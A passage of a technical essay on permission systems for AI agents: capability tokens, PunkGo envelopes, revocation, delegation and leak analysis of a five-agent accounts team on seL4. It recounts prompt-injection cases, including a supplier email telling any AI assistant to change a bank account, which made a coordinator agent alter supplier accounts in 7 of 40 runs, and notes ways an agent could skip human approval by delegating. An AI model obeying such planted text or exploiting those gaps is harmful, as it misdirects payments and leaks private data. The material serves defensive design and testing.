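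Leak prevention has a comparable limit. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a system that ignores the content and volume of messages cannot prevent every leak through a permitted destination that an attacker can see. If the system allows a harmless message, it must also allow one that contains a secret when the sender, purpose, data label, operation and destination are the same, because it cannot distinguish them. A filter that reads the content can catch the secret, but the one they tested also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, in which the agent was supposed to send confidential data to the user or to an internal record. The firm can avoid this trade-off for the payments file if the agent that sends it to the bookkeeper cannot write to anyone else.

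## Passing authority to other agents and taking it back

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they also mean agents often need one another's help. Suppose the firm's payments agent receives 40 invoices and starts a helper to compare them with the ledger. The helper needs permission only to read the ledger, and it should lose that permission when the job is done.

### Giving a helper less than one's own access

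Someone with permission to edit a permission table has to add a row for the helper, and that person is probably unavailable at midnight. It is easier to let the helper inherit the payments agent's whole row, including the right to pay, as sub-agents in *Ring-0 by Default* could write wherever their parents could.

With capabilities, the payments agent can hand over a read-only copy of its own capability for the ledger without waiting for anyone.

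A permission table can also support delegation if the system lets an agent add entries for a sub-agent, but only for permissions the agent already has. The agent system has to enforce this limit itself because, as Zou and colleagues point out, a conventional operating system treats an agent giving a sub-agent too much power as ordinary communication between programs.

An agent can also delegate work without passing on any authority. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, agents hand each other tasks over delegation links, each a pair of memory regions that only two agents share. The agent giving out work can write to one region and only read the other, and the agent doing the work has the opposite rights, so each knows who wrote what it reads. The links carry text but no capabilities. If the coordinator asks the payment agent to pay an invoice, the payment agent uses its own channel to the bank.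 Nobody has to work out a narrower grant, but the payment agent now uses its own authority at another agent's request, so it risks becoming a confused deputy that is misled into misusing that authority.

### PunkGo's envelopes

PunkGo combines a permission table with a rule for narrowing permissions. An agent's row in the table limits what the agent may ever change, and an envelope authorizes some of those changes for a while. According to PunkGo's architecture document, an envelope's fields include the agent that receives it, the person or agent that granted it, a budget, target patterns, action types, an optional time limit and any rules that hold an action for human approval.

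In Zhang's system, only humans can create agents. An agent that tries to create one gets an error, but it can issue a sub-envelope to an agent that already exists. The sub-envelope's targets, actions and budget must fall within what remains of the issuer's envelope, so authority cannot grow as it passes along a chain.

Suppose the firm's owner gives the research agent an envelope with a budget of 100 that allows it to create and mutate `workspace/docs/*`. The agent makes two changes at 15 units each, which leaves 70. It then asks a formatting agent to tidy the report and requests a sub-envelope for that agent. PunkGo's published envelope code compares the budget, then the actions, then the targets.

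| Requested sub-envelope | Result |
|---|---|
| 40 units, mutate, `workspace/docs/report.md` | accept |
| 80 units, mutate, `workspace/docs/report.md` | refuse: only 70 units remain |
| 40 units, execute, `workspace/docs/report.md` | refuse: the issuer may not execute |
| 40 units, mutate, `workspace/accounts/may.csv` | refuse: outside the issuer's targets |
| 40 units, mutate, `workspace/docs/**` | accept, although it is wider than the issuer's own |

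With the first sub-envelope, the formatting agent can make two changes for 30 units, and the remaining 10 are not enough for a third. Each change must also match the formatting agent's own row in the table, so the sub-envelope in the last line does harm only if that row already covers the subfolders. In that case, the research agent has authorized changes it could not make itself.

The ban on agents creating agents makes it easy to trace responsibility, because every agent has a chain of creators that leads back to a person. But it also means the payments agent cannot start the helper it needs at midnight, so the firm has to create helpers in advance and leave them idle, with rows in the permission table that cover any work they might be given.

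The function that compares envelopes also ignores their time limits and approval rules. If the owner's envelope lasts an hour and requires human approval for every change, a sub-envelope with no time limit and no approval rules would still pass. The research agent could then avoid asking a human by giving the job to another agent. The code that calls the function could add the missing checks, but the function's comment lists only budget, targets and actions as things that must not grow.

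The budget test has a similar gap because it subtracts what the issuer has spent but not what it has promised to others. If 70 units remain, two sub-envelopes of 70 units each would both pass. The architecture document describes budgets as charged to the grantor's energy balance, which may stop the overspending later. But if the research agent has a large balance, that limit is much looser than the 70 units its owner intended.

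The published tests use a parent envelope of 10,000 units. The function accepts a child envelope of 5,000 units and refuses one that has 20,000 units or includes an action the parent lacks. None of the tests covers a wider pattern, a missing time limit or two children at once.

### Comparing one pattern with another

The error in the table's last line also affects the creation of agents. PunkGo's `validate_child_targets` compares a child agent's row with that of the parent agent that created it, but treats the child's pattern as plain text. If the parent's pattern is `workspace/docs/*`, the function therefore accepts `workspace/docs/**` for the child, although only the child's pattern matches `workspace/docs/2026/report.md`.

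In symbols, the function tests whether c ∈ match(p), which is a question about one string. The correct condition is

match(c) ⊆ match(p)

The parent's pattern must therefore match every target that the child's pattern matches. Testing examples cannot prove this, because a pattern with a wildcard matches an unlimited number of targets.

The function also refuses some permissions that it should allow. Suppose a parent agent has one entry for creating files in `workspace/docs/*` and another for mutating them. A child with a single entry for both actions would have no more power than its parent, but the function refuses it because no single parent entry covers both. The full condition is that whenever the child may perform an action on a target, the parent may too, regardless of how their permissions are divided into entries. An unnecessary refusal is safe, and the parent can avoid it by writing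 two entries for the child.

This code is from PunkGo release 0.5.0. The change table in the 0.5.1 README ends at 0.5.0 and lists no correction, but it may omit small fixes. A firm should therefore test its own version by trying to create an agent with `workspace/docs/**` from an account that holds only `workspace/docs/*`.

OpenFang, another runtime for agents, also has a rule that a child agent cannot have more authority than its parent. Unlike PunkGo's ban on agents creating agents, this rule lets an agent start its own helper at any hour. But it also relies more on the code that compares the child's authority with the parent's, because a hijacked agent can request any child it likes and keep trying until a faulty check accepts one that exceeds its parent.

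For patterns built from simple wildcards, a program can check exactly whether the child grant is too wide. It constructs a small state machine that accepts the targets matched by c but not by p, and the child is too wide if that machine accepts anything. Few developers would write this for a permission check, so it makes sense to choose a grant format that is easier to compare.

Capiscio's *Delegated Authority Envelopes*, a vendor's specification for passing authority between agents, uses dotted names and matches them by prefix. Under such a scheme, `ledger.invoices.november` falls within `ledger.invoices` because the longer name begins with the shorter one. The comparison has to use the whole parts between dots, or `ledger.invoices_private` would also fall within `ledger.invoices`. Prefixes are less expressive than wildcards. For example, a firm could not use a prefix to grant access to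 every file ending in `.csv`.

Macaroons avoid the comparison. Each holder adds a restriction, and the service checks all of them on every request. If the first restriction limits a token to `workspace/docs/*` and a later one names `workspace/docs/**`, a request has to match both, so the second pattern grants no extra access. PunkGo could do the same by checking every envelope in the chain whenever an agent acts. Each request would take slightly longer, but a badly written sub-envelope could never widen an agent's access.

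### Taking back an entry in a table

Deleting an entry from the permission table stops the agent's next request that relies on it, as long as the system doesn't keep the results of earlier permission checks. Deleting the entry doesn't cancel a transfer already sent to the bank or make the agent forget what it has read.

Revoking permissions is harder when agents can pass them on. If the payments agent has added an entry for its helper, deleting the payments agent's own entry leaves the helper's in place. The system needs to record which entry each one came from, so that when someone revokes an entry, it can also remove those that came from it.

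PunkGo stores the parent's number in every sub-envelope, which makes it possible to revoke a sub-envelope along with its parent. But its published authorization check covers only whether the agent's own envelope is active, expired or revoked. Revoking the research agent's envelope would therefore stop the formatting agent only if another part of the kernel also marks the sub-envelope as revoked or checks the parent.

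Expiry also depends on other code. One function compares the current time with the envelope's expiry time and reports whether the kernel should mark the envelope as expired. If the stored time is not a valid number, the function reports that the envelope has not expired, so a corrupted date gives an agent an envelope with no time limit. This is the opposite of PunkGo's default for missing permissions.

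A blunter method is to stop the agent altogether. PunkGo can freeze an agent and unfreeze it later, or terminate it. This is useful in an emergency, when nobody has time to work out which of the agent's entries is dangerous, but it also stops all of the agent's legitimate work.

### Taking back a capability

Capabilities are harder to revoke than permission table entries because an agent may have copied them. If the payments agent gives a helper a capability for the ledger and the helper passes it to another agent, the firm has no obvious single place to look up who holds it.

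A kernel that stores all the capabilities can track their copies. seL4 uses a derivation tree to record which capability each copy came from. Whoever holds the original can ask the kernel to revoke its descendants. The kernel deletes them from every program's set and leaves the original in place, so the payments agent keeps its own access while both helpers lose theirs. Revocation takes effect at once, though the work grows with the number of copies, and it only applies to capabilities inside that kernel. Alhindi's teams don't need revocation because their capabilities don't change after the system starts.

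A program can also prepare for revocation before it shares anything. The payments agent creates a small forwarding object that passes requests on to the ledger, and gives the helper a capability for this forwarder instead of the ledger itself. To revoke access, it disables the forwarder. If the helper has passed its capability on to other agents, they lose access too, because their requests go through the same forwarder. Miller and colleagues used this arrangement in 2003 to answer the claim that nobody can revoke a capability. The forwarder adds a step to each request, and the payments agent has to create it before sharing access, because it cannot put a forwarder in front of a direct capability it has already given away.

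Neither method works for a signed token that an agent has sent across the internet. The bank's server accepts any token with a valid signature, and no kernel can delete the copies. The usual solutions are to make tokens expire quickly or keep a list of cancelled ones.

For example, the bank issues a token at 9:00 that lasts 15 minutes. At 9:02, the firm discovers that an attacker has taken over the payments agent and revokes the token. The attacker can make a payment every two seconds, and the damage depends on how the bank checks tokens.

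| What the bank checks | Token stops working | Payments after 9:02 |
|---|---|---|
| Its list of cancelled tokens, at every request | 9:02 | 0 |
| A copy of the list, updated every five minutes from 9:00 | 9:05 | 90 |
| The expiry time only | 9:15 | 390 |
| The expiry time only, with one-minute tokens that the agent must renew | 9:03 at the latest | up to 30 |

A shorter token lifetime reduces the damage an attacker can do with a token, but agents must renew more often. An eight-hour job takes 32 tokens that last 15 minutes each, or 480 that last one minute. If the issuing service fails, agents with one-minute tokens stop working within a minute. The service must also check at each renewal that the agent still has permission, or an attacker can keep renewing the token.

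A list of cancelled tokens brings a table back into the capability design. Unlike a permission table, it records what to refuse, so the bank accepts any validly signed token that isn't on the list. If a cancellation goes missing, the token keeps working, whereas a missing entry in a default-deny permission table only causes a refusal. If the bank cannot reach the list, it must either refuse everyone or accept tokens that the firm may have cancelled.

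The two methods work well together because short lifetimes keep the list small. A token that expires at 9:15 can come off the list at 9:15. Cancelling the payments agent's token should also cancel the narrower one it gave its helper. Chio, the agent kernel that validates signed tokens, checks whether anyone has revoked a token or any of its ancestors.

Spending limits raise the same problem. Suppose a token allows payments of up to 500 euros in total, and the payments agent gives copies to two helpers. Each helper could spend 500 euros unless the bank keeps a running total for all the copies. The signature proves that the limit is genuine but cannot record how much of it remains. IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft specification, therefore ties every holder in a chain of capabilities to one shared store, which registers capabilities, reserves amounts and records what holders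 have used. The draft also lets an operator freeze part of that store. This design gives up one of the main attractions of tokens, that a service can check them without consulting a central record.

### Permissions that change while a request waits

A delay between the check and the action can also undermine revocation. PunkGo may hold a request for hours until a human answers, and the agent's permissions may change in the meantime.

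Suppose the research agent asks at 9:00 to change a report, and the kernel holds the request and reserves 15 units of energy. At 9:20, the owner removes the agent's permission for that folder. At 9:40, a colleague who doesn't know about the removal approves the request. If the kernel relied on its permission check from 9:00, the change would go through.

Zhang's kernel instead resubmits the original request from the beginning. It checks whether the agent is still active, whether its row still covers the target, and whether its envelope still authorizes the action, so the request fails at 9:40. Two markers in the resubmitted request stop the kernel from holding it again and from reserving the energy twice. These markers are in the part of a request that agents normally fill in, so the kernel must remove them from anything an agent submits to prevent it from marking its own request as approved.

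This is the right design for changes that have not happened yet, but a refusal at 9:40 cannot undo a command the agent has already run.

The details of a request may also change between approval and execution. For example, someone might edit a supplier's account number after a person has approved the payment. Cloudflare's 2026 design for controlling agents freezes the complete request, including the recipient and any other details that affect its reach. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* requires the system to check and then execute that frozen version.

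### Authority that only shrinks during a task

In Cloudflare's design, an agent's authority can fall during a task but never rise. People define a template for each kind of task in advance. When a task starts, the system takes the permissions shared by the template, the person behind the task and the agent service, then applies the data owner's rules. The resulting permissions are the most the agent and any sub-agents can have during the task. The agent receives a credential that expires no later than the task.

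Silverlock's Trust Ratchet then removes permissions automatically after certain events. The main trigger is reading protected data, because an agent that has read secrets and can still contact the outside world could leak them.

Silverlock's example is a nightly job that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. It runs as follows:

1. The task starts with a ten-minute ceiling. The agent may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team.
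2. The agent requests the report. Since the report is protected, the system holds it back and removes access to the processor and its support desk.
3. Once every enforcement point has confirmed the change, the system releases the report to the agent, which then reads the ledgers.
4. A memo in one ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the system refuses.

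The original ceiling included the support desk, so a fixed list of permissions for the task would have allowed the leak. The network also blocks a direct connection to the same address, in case the agent finds a way around the tool. The agent can still post its summary, but a trusted program restricts it to a status and some totals, so there is no free text where the agent could hide an account history.

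In the example with the 15-minute token, an attacker could keep using the token until the bank learned of the revocation. Silverlock's design makes the agent wait, withholding the secret data from the model until every component confirms that the old permissions have stopped working. This matters when several sub-agents work in parallel, because one could otherwise read the ledger while another still had an open connection to the outside. The system also has to close existing connections and cancel work that began under the old permissions.

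A person can approve a risky action within a task's current limits, but approval cannot raise the task's maximum permissions or restore permissions it has lost. Any action beyond the current limits needs a new task in a fresh environment. If the new task receives protected data from the old one, it starts out restricted unless an authorized person has declared the data less sensitive. Without this restriction, an agent could regain its permissions by passing its notes to a successor.

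This restriction also blocks harmless work. Once the reconciliation agent has read the processor's report, it cannot ask the support desk about an error it found there. Silverlock accepts that broad rules will block legitimate actions and proposes using the log of refusals to improve future templates, with a person reviewing each change. Repeated refusals alone do not justify a wider template, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

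The design also assumes that each task has a single source of authority. If an agent serves a shared channel where Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an answer prepared for Alice could reveal those figures to Bob. Limiting the agent to what both may see would be safe but would make it much less useful. Silverlock considers the general problem unsolved.

Cloudflare's document describes an architecture but gives no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much work it blocks. The design's logic is sound as long as the agent can't bypass the checks and somebody has correctly labelled the protected data. It doesn't depend on capabilities, because the system could instead store the shrinking ceiling as a row in a permission table and delete entries from it, provided that every enforcement point reads the same row.

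### Whether capabilities spread out of control

An old objection to capabilities is that they can't be contained, because holders can freely pass them on. A firm can look up who may use the bank account in a permission table, but any holder of a capability may have given a copy to someone else, and a program that should be confined might obtain one.

W. E. Boebert made the objection precise in 1984, using a system with two levels of secrecy. Programs at the secret level may read public files but must not write to them, because that could leak secrets. In the firm, the payments agent would be at the secret level and the research agent's notes would be public. Suppose the research agent has a token for writing to its notes and copies the token into them. The payments agent may read the notes, so it can take the token and use it to write to them. If an attacker controls both agents, the payments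 agent can leak the ledger's contents through the notes, although nobody granted it permission to write there.

Miller and colleagues replied that this works only if capabilities are ordinary data. In a system that keeps capabilities separate from data, the research agent can write down the number of the slot that holds its capability, but the payments agent gains no access from that number. To pass on the capability itself, an agent needs a channel to the recipient that carries capabilities, and the system can refuse to grant that channel. Two agents with no such channel between them, direct or through others, cannot share a capability even if they cooperate.

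Formal proofs support this reply. Shapiro and Weber proved in 2000 that the confinement mechanism of EROS, a capability kernel that predates seL4, works in a formal model of the system. The seL4 proofs go further because they cover the kernel's actual code. They show that under a policy that keeps capabilities from passing between programs, no program can gain authority the policy doesn't allow.

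Boebert's objection still applies to tokens sent as data, such as macaroons. The problem is worse for agents than it was for programs in 1984 because agents pass so much text to one another. A permission table has an advantage here, because no text that the payments agent reads can add an entry to that agent's row.

Binding a token to its holder removes much of that advantage. In Cloudflare's design, a token works only with a secret key that the software around the model keeps and the model never sees, so a copied token is useless on its own. Silverlock notes a gap in DPoP, an existing standard for this kind of binding. The proof sent with each request covers the web address and the type of request but not its contents, so it cannot by itself show that a payment's amount or recipient is the one the system approved.

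Even perfect confinement doesn't stop the research agent from persuading the payments agent to make a transfer, so what an agent can bring about also depends on which agents it can talk to and what they can do.

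## Finding out what an agent or a team can reach

Someone reviewing the firm's agents usually starts with one of two questions. After a leak from the ledger, they ask who can reach it. Before connecting a new tool to the mail agent, they ask what that agent can already reach.

### Reading the matrix both ways

In the access matrix, the ledger's column shows who can reach the ledger, which is only the payments agent, and the mail agent's row shows the four things the mail agent can reach. A system that stores columns, as AIOS does, has to search them all to assemble a row. A system that stores rows has to search them all to assemble a column, whether each row is a list in a permission table or a set of capabilities in seL4's kernel memory. Either search is quick for a few dozen agents, so neither design has much of an advantage while one system holds all the records.

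It may be impossible to list every signed token in circulation. The bank can record every macaroon it issues, but the payments agent can add a restriction to its copy and pass the restricted copy to a helper without telling the bank. The bank learns about the helper only when the helper uses the token. The bank's records show the maximum access that outstanding tokens allow and when they expire, but not who holds them.

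OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, distinguishes an agent's reachable surface from its maximum completed effect. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For example, if a person must approve any payment above 500 euros, a payments agent can still reach the whole bank account, but it can't complete a larger payment alone. It can still make many payments of up to 500 euros unless the total is also limited.

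### Permissions that can spread

Even a complete list of permissions shows only what agents can access now. Suppose the mail agent owns the address book and lets the research agent read it. This adds one entry to the matrix, but what agents can access next depends on the rules for changing the matrix.

| Who may grant "read" | Who chooses the next readers |
|---|---|
| Only the owner | The mail agent |
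| Anyone who can read | The mail agent, the research agent and everyone they choose |

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of such rules and every starting matrix, whether a given right will ever leak. A right leaks when a rule enters it in a cell that did not contain it. In their model, each rule is a command that checks the matrix for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys parties and objects.

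In their proof, Harrison and colleagues use the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will reach its final state. Each tape cell is represented by a party in the matrix. A right that the party has over itself stands for the symbol in the cell, and another marks the machine's position and current state. "Own" rights link neighbouring cells.

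Suppose the machine is in state q and reads X, so it writes Y, moves left and enters state p. If s and s′ are neighbouring cells, the matching command checks that

own ∈ A[s, s′], q ∈ A[s′, s′] and X ∈ A[s′, s′]

It then replaces X with Y, deletes q from A[s′, s′] and enters p in A[s, s]. Another command creates a new party when the machine needs more tape. The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm that detected every leak would also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state.

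The theorem rules out a tool that gives the right answer for every set of rules, but the firm can still analyse its own system, and it can settle simple rules like those in the table by hand. If no command can create parties or objects, the question becomes decidable, but Harrison and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete, which probably means the time needed grows exponentially. Agent systems often fall outside this case because agents start sub-agents, which are new parties.

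The theorem is no reason to prefer capabilities to tables, because the difficulty comes from the rules for changing permissions, not from where the system stores them. Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* gives an algorithm for the Graham-Denning scheme, an early set of rules for an access matrix in which owners control who may use their resources. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the input size.

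In their 1976 paper, Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted parties from the matrix before the test, because an owner who can grant a right makes almost any system look unsafe. Li and Tripunitara object that others may use a trusted party as an intermediary even if it never starts a change itself. The firm should therefore keep a trusted agent in the analysis and assume only that it won't start changes.

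### Checking for leaks with take-grant

A system can make leaks easier to detect by fixing its rules in advance. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, analyses the take-grant model, which draws permissions as arrows and has four rules for changing them:

- **Take:** an agent with "take" over another party can copy that party's rights.
- **Grant:** an agent with "grant" over another party can give it copies of its own rights.
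- **Create:** an agent can create a new party or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** an agent can delete rights that it holds.

Suppose the payments agent can read the ledger and has "take" over the research agent. The research agent has no rights over the payments agent, so the ledger looks safe from it. But an attacker who controls both agents can pass the right to read the ledger the other way:

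1. The research agent creates an empty container and keeps "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The payments agent takes "grant" over the container from the research agent.
3. The payments agent grants the container the right to read the ledger.
4. The research agent takes that right from the container.

Two cooperating agents can therefore pass rights in either direction along a take or grant arrow. To check whether an agent could ever obtain a right, a program searches for a suitable chain of these arrows between that agent and a party that already has the right. Bishop notes that the search takes time proportional to the size of the starting graph, even if agents can create any number of new objects.

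This result applies to a real kernel, seL4. *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, by Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, describes the kernel's access control as a take-grant system and gives machine-checked proofs that the question is decidable for this model and that the system can confine a group of programs.

### Information that moves without permission changes

A planted instruction can travel between agents without any change in permissions. Bishop uses separate rules to trace where information could flow. In the firm, three of these rules are enough to connect a stranger's web page to the payments agent.

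| Rule | What the agents may do | Possible flow |
|---|---|---|
| Post | The research agent writes notes that the mail agent reads. | Research agent to mail agent |
| Spy | The mail agent learns what the research agent knows, and the research agent reads the web. | Web to mail agent |
| Pass | The mail agent learns what is on the web and can write to the payments agent. | Web to payments agent |

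These flows are part of the agents' normal work, so the firm needs a way to pick out the dangerous ones. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule of thumb. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. The firm's mail agent has all three, because it reads mail from strangers, has access to private correspondence and can send messages. The payments agent passes on its own, since it reads only the ledger. But the rule applies to one agent at a time, so it doesn't cover the route from the web through the other two agents.

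### A check of the whole accounts office

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* extends the Rule of Two to a team of five agents in an accounts office. One is a coordinator, and the other four handle email, invoices, approvals and payments. Their five tools are an inbox, the firm's records, a calculator, the bank and a ledger. The ledger is a log of who did what, and agents can only add entries to it. Including a supervisor, drivers and network software, the system has 22 protection domains, 43 channels and 74 memory regions.

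The build tool lists every capability in a report of 60,207 lines, which is far too long for a person to review. Alhindi therefore wrote a program that reads the report, the description of the system's memory and the tables that link badges to functions. It works as follows:

1. For each agent a, find F(a), the set of functions that the agent can call.
2. Use the labels in the policy file to mark functions that return untrusted input (U), return private data (P), or change something or send it out (C).
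3. Draw an arrow from agent x to agent y if x can write to memory that y reads, or to a tool that y reads from.
4. Follow the arrows from every agent that has a U function. The agents that untrusted text can reach, including the starting ones, form the set R(U).
5. Do the same for private data to find R(P).

An agent breaks the rule alone if F(a) contains all three kinds of function. The team breaks it if

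∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) contains a C function

In other words, the program looks for any agent that can change something and that both untrusted text and private data can reach.

| Agent | Functions that carry a label | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | inbox (U) | passes | passes |
| Invoice | records (P), ledger (C) | passes | fails |
| Coordinator | bank status (P), payees, stopping agents, ledger (C) | passes | fails |
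| Approval | records (P), approving, ledger (C) | passes | fails |
| Payment | bank status (P), paying, ledger (C) | passes | fails |

In the team, the email agent passes because it cannot change anything, but it lets in text from strangers. It hands invoices to the invoice agent, which reports to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, and the approval and payment agents read them. Each of these connections has a purpose, so a reviewer checking them one by one could reasonably approve them all.

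### What happened in the live runs

Alhindi tested whether an attack could use the route to the coordinator by writing a malicious email from a supplier's usual address, as if someone had taken over the supplier's mailbox. It contained an invoice that matched a real order and said the supplier had a new bank account. A note told any AI assistant to update the account before the firm approved the invoice. The mailbox also contained two honest invoices, and the user asked the coordinator to process everything.

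In the altered team, a small parser with no language model replaces the email agent. It returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, or reports that the email isn't an invoice. Each team ran 40 times from a fresh start.

| Outcome | Original team | Team with the parser |
|---|---|---|
| The note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
| A supplier's account changed | 7 | 0 |
| The attacker received a payment | 0 | 0 |

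In one of the seven runs with a changed account, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. No money went to the wrong account, because the approvals had already tied each invoice to the old account. However, the next payment to any supplier with a changed account would have gone to the new one.

The runs show that at least one route in the graph is dangerous in practice. They don't establish a general attack rate, because they used one email, one team and one older model, GPT-4o mini. Zero in 40 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. The stronger evidence for the parser is that it doesn't pass on free text, so no model receives the note.

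Someone has to inspect the parser's code as well as the graph, because the graph alone does not establish that the parser is safe. The program skips the parser when it computes R(U), which is safe only if the returned fields contain nothing harmful. If the supplier field could contain any text, an attacker could put an instruction there, and the program would still report that the team passes.

A parser also works only when the team needs a few fixed fields. An agent that summarises customers' complaints has to read what they wrote. For such cases, Alhindi suggests that the firm remove the exposed agents' access to private data, their ability to act, or the connections through which the text arrives. The firm can rerun the program after each proposed change to see whether the change removes the risk.

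### Why the layout has to be fixed

The search through the graph is simple, and it is useful because the program takes the arrows from the same specification that the kernel enforces. Nobody can add a channel or a shared memory region after the system starts, so an agent can't use a connection that isn't in the graph, provided the trusted parts work correctly. Those parts include the relay that carries every agent's conversation to the language model. The relay runs outside seL4, and if a fault mixed up two conversations, text would pass between agents along a route that isn't in the graph.

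A person writes the labels, and the kernel does not check them. In the accounts office, the records are labelled as private data but not as untrusted input. If a supplier could add comments to an order in those records, the labelling would be wrong and the program would miss a route. Labels can also go out of date. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only tool a function that changes data, so it recommends blocking new functions until someone has reviewed them. This risk is greatest with outside services, because their owners can change them without anyone rebuilding the firm's system.

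The check does not cover agents that a team creates while running, because they change the graph after the review. seL4 allows such teams, but Alhindi notes that the analysis would then have to follow the system as it changes. The firm could repeat the search before it allows each new agent to start, which takes little computation for a graph of this size. It could also require that a new agent receive only part of its parent's permissions and connections. The program could then treat a parent and all its descendants as a single agent, since together they could reach nothing that the parent could not. This would cause some false alarms but would not miss a route.

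### Whether a permission table would work as well

A permission table could support the same analysis, since the program needs only a list of which agents can call which functions and where they can write and read. The table would have to meet three conditions:

- It covers every resource and every connection between agents.
- Agents cannot get around it.
- It stays fixed after the review, or the system repeats the analysis before each change.

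The AIOS table does not meet the coverage condition because it can record access only to other agents' data, so the web, the mail account and the bank account would be missing from the graph. PunkGo's entries cover more kinds of target, but its kernel lets every agent read everything. Any agent that can write through the kernel can therefore pass text to all the others, so the graph would have arrows from each writer to every other agent. If any agent in the team read untrusted input and any agent held private data, the program would probably flag every agent that could change something. PunkGo's agents also act outside its kernel, where they may have connections that the graph does not show.

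A fixed table in a separate process would do much better if every tool and every message had to go through it. seL4 makes it easier to cover every route because a program starts with no access, so the list of its capabilities is also the list of what it can reach. With a table on an ordinary operating system, the firm has to find and close every other route itself, such as a shared folder or an open network port.

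### AgenticOS and combinations of permitted calls

A single agent can also do harm by combining calls that are individually safe. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that looks for such combinations. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest listing the data, tools and destinations its task needs. A builder program then creates an environment that contains only the matching functions, so an agent that did not declare network access has no function for using the network.

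The paper gives the following chain of calls as an example:

`FetchJSON` → `ModelSummarize` → `WriteDeclaredDoc` → `UploadArtifact` or `SendMessage`

An agent might use this chain to publish a weekly report, or to summarise confidential data and send it to an outsider. The builder draws a graph of the calls in the agent's code and looks for paths from sensitive input to an outside destination. While the agent runs, the system labels data with its source and checks the labels before anything leaves. It can block the output, remove sensitive parts or ask a person.

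The arrows in Alhindi's graph connect agents, while those in AgenticOS connect the calls that one agent makes, so AgenticOS can be more precise. It could let an agent send out a public price list but not the ledger, even though both go through the same function. Alhindi's program would flag the agent in both cases because it checks only what an agent could receive and do. But AgenticOS must keep the labels correct when a language model mixes several sources in one summary. The safe approach is to give the summary the labels of everything the model read, which might block most outputs after a few documents.

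Agents choose many of their calls while they work, which limits what the builder can learn from their code. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that no program can determine in advance what arbitrary code will do. They would require high-risk agents to use a restricted language and would reject any call that the builder does not recognise. Their design is still a concept and has not been tested, so there is no evidence yet of how many harmful chains it would catch or how much ordinary work it would block. It also relies on trusted code beyond seL4's kernel, including the builder and the component that checks every call.

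### Recording refusals

A review before launch shows what agents could do, but the firm needs a log to find out what they tried. The log should include refused requests because they give early warning of an attack, although PunkGo omits them. If the log contains only completed payments, a week with no suspicious payments could mean either that nobody attacked or that the system stopped a hundred attempts. OpenAI recommends recording each decision to allow or refuse an action, along with the action's result, so that investigators can tell blocked attempts from actual damage.

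A permission table makes it easy to keep useful records of refused requests. The checking code receives the agent's identity, the operation and the resource, so it can log "research agent, pay, bank account". In seL4, a call on an empty slot never reaches the bank tool, so the tool cannot record it, and it is hard to tell from the slot number what the agent was trying to do. The agent's own program could report the failure, but an attacker who controls that program can suppress the report. Illegal writes to shared memory are easier to notice, because the kernel reports them to the supervisor, and the supervisor leaves the agent stopped.

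For each call, AgenticOS would log the caller, the capability, the policy version, the outcome of the check, and fingerprints of the input and output. The log would therefore include refused calls to declared functions. However, an agent has no function to call for anything outside its manifest, so an attempt to reach something outside it might leave no entry.

A log is much more useful if agents cannot choose the name on their entries. In Alhindi's system, the ledger identifies each caller by a badge that the kernel supplies. A hijacked invoice agent can write a false note, but it cannot make the note appear to come from the approval agent. On a system like the AIOS server, where the sender fills in the name, an attacker could blame another agent. For calls between machines, the firm has to rely on whatever system identifies the remote programs. *Delegation Without Trust* similarly notes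 that tokens bound to their holders are only as reliable as that identification.

Even a reliable name identifies only the agent that acted. When the coordinator changed a supplier's account, a correct log entry would name the coordinator, although the instruction came from an email. *Delegation Without Trust* would also require a link from each privileged action to the chain of delegation behind it, but that chain leads from the user to the coordinator and looks proper. To find the email, investigators need the text that the agents passed to each other. Only one agent can write to each memory region in a delegation link, so saved copies of those regions would show which agent passed on the instruction at each step. The copies would also contain the firm's private data, so the firm would have to decide how long to keep them and which agents and people may read them.

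## Measuring what the limits stop under attack

The firm can review its agents' permissions before launch and log what they do afterwards. To find out how well the limits hold, somebody also has to attack the system on purpose. The result depends heavily on what kind of attacker they imitate.

### A text attacker and a code attacker

A text attacker can only write something that an agent will read, such as an email, and succeeds only if the model follows the instructions in it. A code attacker controls the agent's program, perhaps through a malicious plugin, and can send any request the program can send.

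A test with a text attacker measures the model and the limits together. If the attack fails, the system may have refused a call, or the model may have ignored the instruction. A test with a code attacker measures only the limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, does this by assuming that the model will make whatever tool call the attacker chooses. It defends the assumption by citing a contest of 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models complied with some, at rates of 0.5 to 8.5 percent.

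Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, draw a related distinction between confinement and authorization. Confinement means that an agent's actions reach the outside world only through a monitor, even if the agent is hostile. Authorization means deciding which actions to let through. Their system guarantees confinement if the isolation software works correctly, but they can only measure how well it authorizes actions.

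### The seL4 experiment on AgentDojo

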